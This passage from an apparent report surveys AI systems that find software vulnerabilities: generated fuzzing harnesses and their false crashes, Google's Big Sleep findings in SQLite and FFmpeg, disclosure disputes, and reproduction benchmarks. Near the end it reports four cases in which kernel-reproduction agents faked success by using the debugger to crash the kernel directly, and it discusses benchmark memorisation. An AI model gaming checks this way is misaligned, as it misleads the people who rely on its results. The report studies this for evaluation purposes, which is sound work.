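Amusuo and colleagues cite earlier research that traced most of the untested code in OSS-Fuzz projects to the limits of existing harnesses. Writing a new harness takes time and knowledge of the project. Google offers up to $15,000 for harnesses that cover half of a project's code, but few people contribute them.

Google's system for generating harnesses, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, starts by choosing a function that the existing harnesses barely test. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes the steps that follow. The model receives the function's source code, related definitions, existing tests and examples of code that calls the function, and drafts a harness. If the draft doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. The system then runs the harness briefly, because an immediate crash usually means the harness is wrong. In one case,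 the harness tried to open a data field in a nonexistent SQLite table, and the model corrected the harness by having it create the table first. Finally, the system runs the harness for longer, measures how much new code it reaches, and uses a model to judge whether any crash comes from the harness or from the project.

In November 2024, Google announced that this process had found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. The generated harnesses had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. The best-known discovery was CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let a program write outside a block of memory. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing harness could have found it. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix followed a month later.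 The Hacker News (2024) gives its severity score as 4.3 out of 10 (medium), although the flaw could in principle let an attacker run code.

A new harness can also find vulnerabilities in a function that already has one, because a harness can reach every line of a function without trying every combination of settings and values. In cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, an AI-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness.

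By October 2025, the project page listed 30 bugs, only four more than Google had announced almost a year earlier. Nineteen were out-of-bounds reads, which can crash a program or leak data but don't overwrite memory. Google had said in 2024 that its results probably contained more vulnerabilities than it had reported. People still had to review the crashes first, and Google wanted to automate triage well enough to make that unnecessary.

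Newer systems have since done better in at least one comparison. In *FuzzAgent*, a paper on a system of the same name, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 20 widely used C and C++ libraries. OSS-Fuzz-Gen found no bugs and reached about a third as many code branches as FuzzAgent did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OSS-Fuzz-Gen, because Google built it to fill gaps left by existing harnesses and it was run here with DeepSeek V3.2, a model its developers had not chosen.

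### How a harness causes a false crash

Suppose that a library contains this function:

```c
/* Returns the last character of name.
   name must point to a non-empty string. */
char last_char(const char *name) {
    return name[strlen(name) - 1];
}
```

A language model that overlooks the comment might write this harness:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char *name = NULL;
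    if (size > 0)
        name = strndup((const char *)data, size);  // copy as a string
    last_char(name);
    free(name);
    return 0;
}
```

If the input is empty, `name` remains a null pointer, which points to no usable memory, so the program crashes when `strlen` tries to read from it. An input that begins with a zero byte causes a less obvious error. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a string, so `strndup` produces an empty string. `last_char` then reads position −1, the byte before the block, and AddressSanitizer reports a heap buffer overflow, the same type of error as in the toy program `parse_record`.

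Both inputs crash the program on every run and on any machine. Neither reveals a flaw in the library, because the comment rules out both calls. The harness should have skipped these inputs.

Comparing the versions before and after a fix doesn't expose the mistake either. A developer could make `last_char` return 0 for null pointers and empty strings. Neither input would then cause a crash, and an automatic system would record a bug as fixed. Some maintainers would welcome the check as a precaution, but the library worked as documented without it.

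The rerun tests the harness and the library together. To blame the library, a developer needs to know something about the harness as well:

∃x ∈ X : V(P, x) ∧ C(H, x)

As before, V(P, x) means that the program breaks a rule on the input x. H is the harness, ∧ means "and", and C(H, x) means that H calls the library only in permitted ways when given x. The sanitizer checks V, but no general tool checks C, because the rules for calling a function may exist only in a comment, a manual or its users' habits.

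If another part of the library passes a user's name to `last_char` without checking that it isn't empty, an attacker may be able to cause the same crash in a real program. The flaw is then in the calling code, and the harness exposed it by accident.

### False crashes in real libraries

In Google's example, a generated harness for the compression library snappy freed a block of data before snappy had read it. AddressSanitizer correctly reported that the program was using freed memory. A language model examined the crash report and the code, and correctly attributed the crash to the harness.

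Amusuo and colleagues describe a harness for LibRaw, a library that reads photos in cameras' raw formats. The function under test takes a pointer to a complete image structure, which other LibRaw functions prepare. The harness gave it up to 2,048 random bytes instead. The function read those bytes as sizes and memory addresses, and crashed. Unlike `last_char`, this function can't easily check its input, because C has no general way to tell whether a pointer leads to a valid structure.

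A false crash in the video library libaom was harder to recognise. The harness chose between two image formats, I420 and I444. I420 stores colour at half resolution in each direction, so each colour layer needs only a quarter of the space I444 needs. The harness always allocated the smaller amount. Whenever it chose I444, the encoder read past the end of the colour data and crashed six function calls deep inside libaom. The sanitizer's report looked like evidence of a miscalculation in the encoder, and PromeFuzz, an earlier AI system, wrongly attributed the crash to libaom. The harness followed all the rules PromeFuzz had retrieved for the encoding function, but it broke a rule about image layout that was in a different file.

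### How often reviewers reject the crashes

Lyu and colleagues compared FuzzAgent with three earlier systems that use language models to write harnesses. They ran each system on whichever of the 20 libraries it could handle, with five 24-hour runs per library. Each system removed duplicate crashes and those it classified as false. The researchers then checked the remaining crashes by hand.

| System | Crashes blamed on the library | Real | False |
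|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

Someone would have had to examine 844 crashes from the three earlier systems to find ten real bugs. Lyu and colleagues built FuzzAgent and judged the crashes themselves, so the comparison is not independent. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs reported for FuzzAgent, which gives that count outside support, but there is no comparable check on the 834 crashes rejected from the other systems.

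PromptFuzz's main filter is a short trial run that discards any harness that crashes. It discarded 20,737 harnesses this way in these experiments. The trial removes obvious mistakes, but it can miss misuse that only rare inputs trigger. It would also discard a correct harness that quickly finds a real bug.

Amusuo and colleagues studied the problem in OSS-Fuzz-Gen on a larger scale, with 1,555 functions from 336 projects. The system made ten attempts at a harness for each function, improved each harness up to five times, and ran each version for five minutes. The runs produced 4,835 crashes, 70% of which were marked as false. The system's own analysis apparently assigned that label, so the 70% figure is less reliable than the results of Lyu and colleagues' manual review.

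False crashes are likely with OSS-Fuzz-Gen because it often targets functions deep inside a program. These functions rely on earlier code to reject bad data, and the harness bypasses that code. Testing only the functions that outside programs call would avoid many false crashes, but a fuzzer might then take a very long time to reach the deeper code.

### Giving the model the rules first

Amusuo and colleagues first tried to prevent the false crashes. An agent read the target function and the code that calls it, then listed the conditions for a correct call. For LibRaw, one condition was that a preparation function had to run first. The model received this list before writing the harness.

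This improved the harnesses but barely reduced the number of crashes. Another language model judged that the share of harnesses meeting every listed condition rose from 38.9% to 63.1%. Crashes fell from 5,080 to 4,835, or 4.8%. The paper's total of 15% is the sum of the percentages for three groups of functions. Of the 20 remaining crashes that the researchers examined, 16 occurred in functions the agent had not analysed. For three others, the list of conditions was incomplete. The last resulted from a different agent's suggestion for reaching more code, which broke one of the listed conditions.

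### Looking for a path from a real entry point

In the second method, which runs after a crash, an agent examines the functions that call the crashing code and decides whether the crash could happen if the program started at one of its normal entry points. If not, the system treats the crash as false.

In one example, the harness crashed a function in FlatBuffers, a library for storing structured data. The function reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking the buffer's length, and the harness supplied only one byte. The agent found that the project's own tool, `flatc`, first rejects anything shorter than three bytes, and concluded that the crash could not occur in normal use. That is right for `flatc`, but a program that called the function without a length check could still crash.

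The agent rejected 1,696 (61%) of the 2,785 crashes that an earlier agent had attributed to the tested programs. Amusuo and colleagues don't explain how these figures relate to the 70% of crashes marked as false. The remaining 1,089 crashes probably include many duplicates, but they are still a lot for people to review.

It is also unclear how many of the rejected crashes were real bugs. The researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses by hand and found only ten reliable, four of which concerned real bugs. In five of the other ten, the agent misidentified where the crash occurred, often because the earlier agent's diagnosis was imprecise or incomplete.

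Amusuo and colleagues also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes. It reached the same verdict all three times in 68% of cases, almost always that the crash was false. They treat this consistency as a sign of accuracy, but an agent that called every crash false would be perfectly consistent. With simpler instructions, the results differed in 60% of cases, which is a reason to doubt any single verdict.

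Many of the disagreements were about how people use the software. One crash required a user to set a value to zero. In one run, the agent assumed that a user could do this, and in another it assumed that nobody would. Outside programs could trigger another crash through three public functions, but the project itself always called those functions correctly. Whether such a crash counts as a flaw depends on which users the project's maintainers want to protect, so reading more code would not settle it.

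The agent adds about 6 cents to the cost of a harness, which averages 94 cents in total. Human review therefore probably costs far more than generating the harnesses and filtering their crashes.

### Inspecting the program at the moment of the crash

FuzzAgent uses a debugger to collect more evidence before it gives a verdict. It reruns the crashing input, stops the program at the failure and reads the values in memory. It then looks for the rules that apply to those values. In the libaom case, the debugger would show that the image format was I444 and the colour buffers were too small. These values lead to the rule about image layouts, which an agent would have no obvious reason to look up if it saw only the list of function calls. If FuzzAgent still can't tell whether the harness obeyed a rule, it gathers more evidence.

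Lyu and colleagues attribute 239 of PromeFuzz's 315 false reports to missing information about such values. In another 55, PromeFuzz had not retrieved the relevant rule. In the remaining 21, it had enough evidence but misinterpreted it.

The researchers themselves rejected 20 of FuzzAgent's 128 reports, 12 because it had missed a documented rule and eight because it had misjudged the cause. When they gave these 20 cases to a newer model, GLM-5.2, it correctly attributed 14 to the harness. But all 20 were false crashes, so a model that was simply more likely to attribute any crash to the harness would also have scored well. The researchers would also need to test GLM-5.2 on the 102 real bugs to tell whether its judgement had improved.

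### What has to be trusted besides the input

A developer who reruns an input with a generated harness also has to trust that the harness follows the library's rules. Documentation can help check this, but it may be incomplete. After hearing from maintainers, Lyu and colleagues withdrew another six of FuzzAgent's reports. In one, the video library libvpx ran out of memory on a very large image. The maintainers closed the report because they expected such memory use, since the format allows images of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. The rules available to FuzzAgent did not mention this. Two other reports described failures that the maintainers considered out of scope for the current release. Only one of the six was a misuse of the library that the researchers had overlooked.

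Some crashes from generated harnesses come from real bugs. FuzzAgent found 21 bugs in libaom, which the Chromium browser uses. Lyu and colleagues report that an attacker could combine two of them to run code remotely through the video encoder when a particular feature is on. The libaom project has fixed both.

The best way to remove doubts about a harness is to reproduce the crash without it. A developer can confirm seven of the 21 libaom bugs by giving a crafted file or unusual arguments to `aomenc` or `aomdec`, the project's own command-line programs, which users already run. For the other 14, the developer has to read the harness and decide whether a real program could make the same calls.

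## Google's Big Sleep: from the SQLite flaw to the dispute with FFmpeg

Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, can work without a generated harness. It made its first published discovery in SQLite, a widely used database engine, by running a query in SQLite's own command-line program. Anyone with the old code can rerun that query. Later findings raised questions that a rerun could not settle, such as whether attackers already knew of a flaw and who should repair software that volunteers maintain.

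### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) introduced in June 2024. Both worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products. They wanted a language model to work the way a human researcher does, so they gave it four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of a function and the places that use it
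- a sandbox for Python scripts, in which the model can do exact calculations and build complicated input files
- a debugger, in which the model can run the program on an input of its choice
- a reporter, with which the model either claims success or gives up

If the model reports success, a separate component called the Controller checks whether the program crashed. Glazunov and Brand built the target with AddressSanitizer. They used the term "Perfect Verification" for the principle that researchers can set up the search for vulnerabilities so that solutions "can be verified automatically with absolute certainty".

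This check also makes it practical to run many separate attempts. Without it, a person would have to read 20 accounts of supposed flaws to find the correct one. Glazunov and Brand tested the idea on CyberSecEval 2, a set of artificial problems from Meta. The original test gave a model the source code and required an immediate answer, with no reasoning or tools. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the memory-corruption problems, with AddressSanitizer in use throughout, were as follows:

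| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Original prompt, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, shortcut removed | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Naptime's tools made little difference on a single attempt but a large difference over 20 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, a success rate of 0.36 per attempt would have produced a score of about 0.99 after ten attempts (1 − 0.64¹⁰). The actual score was 0.69, so some problems must have been much harder than others.

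The "shortcut" in the table was a mistake in the test. Some problems contained a function that deliberately stopped the program if it received anything but a hexadecimal digit. A model could therefore cause a crash with almost any text, without finding the intended memory error. The Controller would accept it because it could confirm that the program had crashed, but not that the intended error was the cause. Glazunov and Brand discovered this when they reviewed the results.

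They also warned that these problems were easier than real research. Each one contained a flaw, and it was always clear how to deliver the model's input. In a large program, much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker can control.

### The first SQLite flaw

Naptime later became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In November 2024, Project Zero published the agent's first discovery in real software, a flaw in SQLite. The team had chosen SQLite to see whether its agent could find something more serious than the crash Team Atlanta had found there earlier that year, during the AI Cyber Challenge.

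The team used variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from an earlier fix and looks for similar mistakes nearby. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent each remaining change with the developers' description of it. The agent, running on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, then looked for related problems in the current code.

The successful run started from a change to how SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables. A virtual table looks like an ordinary table in a query, but program code generates its rows. The agent's hypothesis was that SQLite handled some conditions incorrectly, but it did not specify exactly which ones. The agent first adapted a test from the change, but the test needed a module missing from the team's build. It then switched to `generate_series`, a virtual table that produces a sequence of numbers.

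SQLite describes each condition to the virtual table with a column number, `iColumn`. Ordinary columns are numbered from 0 upwards. A condition on the ROWID, SQLite's built-in row number, has the special value −1 instead. The function that plans queries on `generate_series` did not allow for this value. In simplified form, it did the following:

```c
int aIdx[7];
iCol = iColumn - 1;               // 0 = start, 1 = stop, 2 = step
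assert(iCol >= 0 && iCol <= 2);   // only in debug builds
aIdx[iCol] = i;                   // -2 lands before the array
```

For a ROWID condition, the subtraction turns −1 into −2, and the last line writes to memory before the start of the array. The agent triggered the error with a single line:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The team's build stopped at the assertion, a check that developers add to catch values they believe are impossible. Release builds omit it. When the team tested without it, the write damaged half of a pointer that the program uses on its next pass through the loop. The team judged this likely to be exploitable, although the effect depends on the compiler and its settings.

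This crash looked much like the shortcut in Meta's test to an automatic check, because an assertion stopped the program in both cases. The researchers had to study the surrounding code to learn that the shortcut was worthless and the crash was potentially dangerous.

The crash also helped the agent, which had found a slightly different bug from the one it set out to find and could explain this bug properly only after the program failed. It then traced the failure to the −1 and wrote a summary that the team considered almost ready to send. SQLite's developers received the report in early October 2024 and fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

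Existing fuzzers had missed the flaw mainly because of how people had set them up. The OSS-Fuzz harness did not include `generate_series`, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the flaw. A third set-up tested the same command-line program as Big Sleep, but few people seem to have used that set-up. The Big Sleep team ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, with this third set-up after making sure that the sample files contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, but AFL had not found the flaw after 150 processor-hours.

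Measuring which code an input reaches gives a fuzzer little help here, since the faulty line also runs in harmless queries. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL because most random changes to a query produce one that SQLite rejects. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the particular target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep, and did not claim that Big Sleep was better than fuzzing in general.

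### The flaw that attackers reportedly knew

In July 2025, Google made a bolder claim about another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers knew of the flaw and were about to use it when Google found it and had it fixed. Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

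A Google spokesperson described the search in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to use an unknown vulnerability, but they could not tell which one. They passed these signs to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. According to Joyce, a person doing this would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Big Sleep may therefore have had a fairly narrow area to search.

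The flaw affects queries that calculate totals or other summaries over a very large number of columns. SQLite stored the position of each column in a 16-bit number, which can hold values only up to 32,767, so 32,768 wraps around to −32,768. The program then uses a negative number as a position in an array, as in the first SQLite flaw. Google's advisory, which Coopersmith (2025) reproduced in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list, describes a read outside the array followed by a write to the same wrong position.

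Outsiders can check this part because the faulty code and the fix are public, and Wiz, a security company, reports that someone later published a proof of concept. Google reported the flaw on 28 June 2025. Its advisory dates the fix to 30 June, while SQLite dates the release containing the fix to 28 June, so the repair took two days at most.

Nobody outside Google can confirm that attackers knew of the flaw. The company would not tell The Record who the attackers were or what evidence its analysts had found. Even if attackers were preparing to use some flaw in SQLite, a rerun cannot show that it was this one. In April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a proof of concept existed but recorded no attacks. The lack of recorded attacks is consistent both with Google having stopped an attack in time and with nobody having planned one.

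It is also unclear how much of the work the agent did. Joyce gives Big Sleep most of the credit, but the official entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025), names Google analyst Vlad Stolyarov as the finder "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

Accounts also differ on how serious the flaw was. Joyce called it critical, but Google scored it 7.2 out of 10 in the CVE entry, which falls in the lower category "high". Red Hat, in *CVE-2025-6965*, also rated it below "critical", because an attacker has to be able to send SQLite complex queries. SQLite's developers mention only a read past the end of an array, whereas Google warns in its advisory that an attacker might be able to run code.

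SQLite's developers argue more generally that few CVEs against their software are real vulnerabilities. Almost all require an attacker who can already run any query, they say, and such an attacker can overload the database with legal queries. This is a good reason to dismiss a bug that only causes a crash, but a weaker reason to dismiss CVE-2025-6965, because taking control of the program would give the attacker a new ability.

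### The first public batch

In early August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the agent found them in a large-scale run. The affected projects included the database Redis, a JavaScript engine, printer software and FFmpeg, a program for playing and converting video. Google gave all 20 the same priority for repair, although it rated their possible impact from low to high.

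According to *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025), the agent found and reproduced the flaws on its own, and people verified them before Google sent the reports. The public could not repeat the check yet, because Google withheld the technical details until the maintainers had time to fix the flaws.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has described its human check more fully for a separate tool. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mandiant's consultants reproduce each finding the agents have confirmed, look for protections elsewhere in the software that would block an attack, and discard any finding that fails. In ten months, the tool had produced tens of thousands of findings but only 12 CVEs, with another dozen on the way. These figures don't give an error rate, because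 the tool also scans private code, whose flaws may never get a CVE.

### FFmpeg and the 1995 video game

Big Sleep's reports to FFmpeg led to a public dispute in late October 2025. The agent had found a flaw in the code that decodes LucasArts Smush, a video format used in the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. Google rated the flaw's impact as medium, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, and FFmpeg's developers quickly fixed it. They also complained that it affected only the first 10 to 20 frames of one old game.

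It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that FFmpeg's developers ask whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without providing fixes. The flaw was real, and the developers objected to the work the report created, although "slop" usually means worthless AI output.

They were angry partly about a policy Google had introduced on 29 July 2025. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google would publish the name of the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline for a fix. Big Sleep would follow the same policy. The early notice contains no technical details and no PoC, although Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* gives the impression that Google discloses the vulnerability itself within a week.

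The rest of the timetable was already in place. Developers have 90 days to fix a flaw, as with OSS-Fuzz. If they meet that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days after the fix before making the flaw public, so that users have time to install the update. A flaw fixed on day 20 would become public on about day 50.

FFmpeg's developers wanted Google to fund the project or stop sending reports, and they have a good case. Volunteers can ignore a vague claim about an obscure decoder much more easily than a reproducible memory error with a public deadline. A company can assign more paid staff to respond to a deadline, but volunteers have to take time from work they consider more important. Google, which uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, had the money and expertise to write the patch.

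Google's case begins with the fact that the flaw existed before Big Sleep found it. The age of the game, *Rebel Assault II*, offers little protection because the attacker chooses the file. In trollied's discussion thread *FFmpeg dealing with a security researcher*, one participant pointed out that if FFmpeg includes the decoder by default, any service that accepts arbitrary videos is at risk. FFmpeg says it aims to play "every video file ever made", so an attacker has many old decoders to choose from. Another participant replied that running FFmpeg on strangers' files without isolating it is dangerous anyway, since nobody seems able to write safe video decoders in C. If so, fixing one decoder adds little safety, but leaving known flaws in place doesn't help either.

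Willis also gave a reason for the early notice that applies well to FFmpeg. Many products contain code from other projects, and a fix protects users only after those products adopt it, which can take months. SQLite fixed CVE-2025-6965 in June 2025, but the vulnerability data that CIRCL reproduces list iPhone and Mac systems as affected up to version 26.0, which Apple released that September. An early notice could prompt companies that use FFmpeg to watch for a fix, but it would not tell them which decoder to turn off in the meantime or help the volunteers write the patch.

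Deadlines have generally worked for Project Zero. Google Project Zero's policy FAQ (2019), with figures updated to July 2025, reports that developers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities before the details became public. Most of those reports predate Big Sleep, so the figure is weak evidence of how a volunteer project would cope with a steady supply of AI findings.

It is also unclear how urgently the average flaw needs fixing. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises Google data in which researchers had seen attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. That seems to support the volunteers, but the figure omits attacks that nobody noticed, and it might be higher if developers fixed fewer flaws. In one case, attackers exploited an AI-found flaw in remote-access software within four days of its disclosure.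 Such speed is a reason to fix flaws quickly, but it also makes publishing the details of an unpatched flaw riskier.

The two sides therefore disagree more about the deadline than about the flaw. The prospect of publication helps users if it leads to a fix that would otherwise have come much later, but if the maintainers have no time to work on a fix, publication mainly informs attackers. The Smush case does not show which effect is stronger, because the developers had already fixed the flaw when they complained.

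### After the dispute

The policy survived the dispute. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of pending reports, was still receiving new entries in November 2026.

Google has meanwhile used AI for much more of its work on Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek puts the year's total at more than 1,800 by late July. Google does not say how many of these flaws Big Sleep found, and it gives much of the credit to a newer system built in early 2026. Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's agent for writing patches, now check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users.

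Chrome's developers receive far more help with each report than FFmpeg's volunteers did. An automated system removes duplicates, reruns the PoC on the affected versions, estimates the severity and finds the right person to fix the bug. Other agents draft several possible patches, choose the best one and write tests before a developer reviews the result. Google says sorting one report by hand used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more. At that rate, 1,072 reports would take at least 89 hours and could take more than 500, not counting repairs.

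To help outside projects, Google joined other donors in giving $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which helps open-source maintainers respond to vulnerability reports. It also helped found Akrites, which is meant to reduce maintainers' workload by collecting reports in one place and providing a team to respond to security incidents. In its July 2026 account of this support, Google does not mention a commitment to send a patch with each report.

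## Benchmarks graded by rerunning, and flaws that do not crash

A list of discoveries such as Big Sleep's doesn't show how often the system searched and found nothing. To measure that, researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark that relies on rerunning can be very large, because a script, rather than an expert, grades the answers. This works best for memory errors, since a sanitizer applies the same rules to every program. A flaw that lets an intruder in without a password usually causes no crash, so a person first has to decide what the program should have refused.

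### Comparing the old version with the repaired one

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned 1,507 old flaws from 188 projects into tasks. OSS-Fuzz had found all of them, so each came with a crashing input. The researchers reran this input on versions from the day of the repair to find the first one that no longer crashed, which identified the change that repaired the flaw. They kept the versions just before and just after that change.

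In the main task, an agent receives the old source code, a program built from it, and a short description of the flaw, such as its type and approximate location. It can try inputs on the old program and revise them, but it doesn't have the repaired program. A script then runs the agent's input x on both versions and accepts it if

V(P, x) ∧ ¬V(P′, x).

In words, the input has to cause a sanitizer error in the old program and none in the repaired one.

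This comparison rules out most crashes unrelated to the repaired code, such as those from a faulty harness, because they normally occur in both versions. It would probably also have exposed the shortcut that Glazunov and Brand found in Meta's test, since repairing the memory error would have left the shortcut in place.

Some wrong answers still pass. Suppose a program mishandles files with a damaged header, and the repair makes it reject all such files immediately. Another file with a damaged header might crash the old program through a second flaw in later code. The repaired program rejects that file, so the script accepts the file as proof of the first flaw. A single change can also repair several flaws. Wang and colleagues used a language model to remove tasks whose developers' notes were vague or described more than one repair. People checked 300 cases and found that the filter's precision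 was 96%.

The script also rejects some genuine discoveries. If the developers' repair was incomplete, an input may trigger the original flaw in both versions and fail the test. An agent that finds an entirely new flaw will usually fail as well, because the repair didn't touch it. When Wang and colleagues examined inputs that crashed the repaired programs, they found 17 incomplete repairs and ten previously unknown flaws. (The paper's summary counts 18 incomplete repairs.)

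SEC-bench, by Lee and colleagues, requires the sanitizer to report the right type of error at the expected location in the code. In the damaged header example, this test would normally expose the second flaw, because the crash would occur somewhere else. But the AI Cyber Challenge showed that the crash location doesn't reliably identify the flaw. A benchmark that applied both tests would accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

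### From 22% to a reported 97%

The first CyberGym scores, from 2025, were low. The best result without extended reasoning was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4 in the agent framework OpenHands. GPT-5 scored 7.7%, or 22.0% with extended reasoning. On SEC-bench's 200 flaws, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid PoCs for 18.0% and patches that stopped the crash for 34.0%. SEC-bench gave the agents the sanitizer's report of the original crash, which CyberGym's main task leaves out. The same framework and model produced PoCs for only 8.8% of a sample of 80 flaws, so small differences between systems may be due to chance or the choice of tasks.

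Scores have since risen steeply. In 2026, Microsoft's MDASH system reportedly scored 88.45% on CyberGym and later 96.55%, which correspond to 1,333 and 1,455 of the full benchmark's 1,507 tasks.

The description in CyberGym's main task spares the agent much of the search, so such a score doesn't mean that a system would find 97% of the flaws in unfamiliar code. CyberGym also has a harder setting, in which the agent receives only the code, and easier ones that add the function calls from the original crash or the repair. Scores are comparable only if the systems had the same help, time and number of attempts.

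Developers can run CyberGym on their own systems, and the documentation for the Claude, Kimi and GLM models includes their results. Because grading is automatic, developers have little discretion over whether an input worked, but they can still put different amounts of effort into getting a score.

Memorisation could also inflate scores, because all the flaws were public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign that it had raised the early scores, but their check can't cover models trained later, which may have seen the repairs to all 1,507 flaws.

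*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from some of the same researchers, covers more of the process. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether agents can discover a flaw, produce a PoC and write a patch.

### Linux kernel flaws, where any crash counted

The kernel is the core of an operating system and is harder to test than an ordinary program. A kernel PoC is usually a program that makes a series of requests to the kernel, and the order and timing of those requests may matter. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), only one team solved the Linux kernel challenge in the semi-final of the AI Cyber Challenge, and the organisers left the kernel out of the final.

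Pu and colleagues built K-REPRO, which starts from the patch that fixed a kernel flaw. Its agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, works with a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the patch, and revises its PoC until the kernel crashes. The 100 test cases came from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for working attacks on the kernel, so all were known to be exploitable.

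K-REPRO reproduced 56 of the flaws in its first run and 52 in its second. Together, the two runs reproduced 63 flaws, and further attempts at the failures added only one more. The average cost in the first run was $4.02 per flaw, including failures, and the average time was 19 minutes.

Much of this success depended on the developers' notes. With the changed code but not the notes, the agent reproduced only 39 flaws. Removing its debugger reduced the total by just one. Pu and colleagues also studied 13 cases that failed in every set-up. In eight, the agent had misunderstood the cause of the flaw. In one of these, the notes and the changed code mentioned one kind of object in memory, but the damage affected a related kind that neither mentioned.

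K-REPRO did worst on race conditions, errors that occur only if operations happen in a particular order. It reproduced seven of the 24 race conditions (29.2%) and 49 of the other 76 flaws (64.5%).

The automatic check was looser than CyberGym's. It accepted any kernel crash, because one kernel flaw can cause several kinds of crash and it is hard to determine by script whether they share a cause. Pu and colleagues therefore checked the logs of the main model's successful cases by hand to confirm that the crashes occurred at the right point.

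The researchers also found four cases in which an agent had crashed the kernel by using the debugger to change its memory or call its functions directly, without triggering the flaw. They counted these cases as failures and added rules to detect them. The original script had checked for a crash in the records of the agent's session. Rerunning the finished PoC on a fresh kernel, with no debugger attached, would probably have exposed all four.

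### Web services, where the PoC runs and nothing happens

To rerun a crash in a file-reading library, a developer needs little more than the program and the file. A web service may also need a server, a database, user accounts and particular settings. If s stands for this state, the claim behind a finding becomes

∃s ∈ S, ∃x ∈ X : V(P, s, x)

where S is the set of states that could reasonably occur in real use, and V now means that the program breaks whatever rule is at issue. Without the restriction to S, someone could switch off a site's login system and then "prove" that strangers can get in.

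Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested three agent frameworks on 80 known web flaws, each with three 2025 models. In one test, the agents received the exact location of the flaw and only had to write a PoC. With OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4, the PoC ran without errors in 70.0% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21.3%. Across all nine combinations of framework and model, 25.0% to 70.0% of the PoCs ran without errors and 8.8% to 21.3% triggered the flaw. A PoC can run to the end even if the server refuses every request it sends.

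Logins were a large part of the problem. The 80 flaws included 12 SQL injections, which let an attacker change the commands a site sends to its database. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 67% of these when the researchers supplied proof of a completed login, 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it had no information about logins.

The same combination reproduced none of the 12 when it had to do everything itself from the source code and the catalogue description. It could trigger most of them once logged in, so writing the PoC was not the main obstacle. No combination built a working test environment for more than 38.8% of the 80 flaws, and the best end-to-end success rate was 22.5% within three attempts. The agents also had no browser, which made logging in harder. Flaws in JavaScript libraries were much easier, with a success rate of 63%, because the agents mostly just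 had to install the library.

### Reproducing catalogue entries of every kind

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a multi-agent system meant to automate the whole process for flaws of any type. Some agents collect the public information about a CVE and install the affected version of the software. Others write a PoC and a "verifier", a script that runs the PoC and checks whether it worked. At each stage, a separate "critic" agent looks for mistakes.

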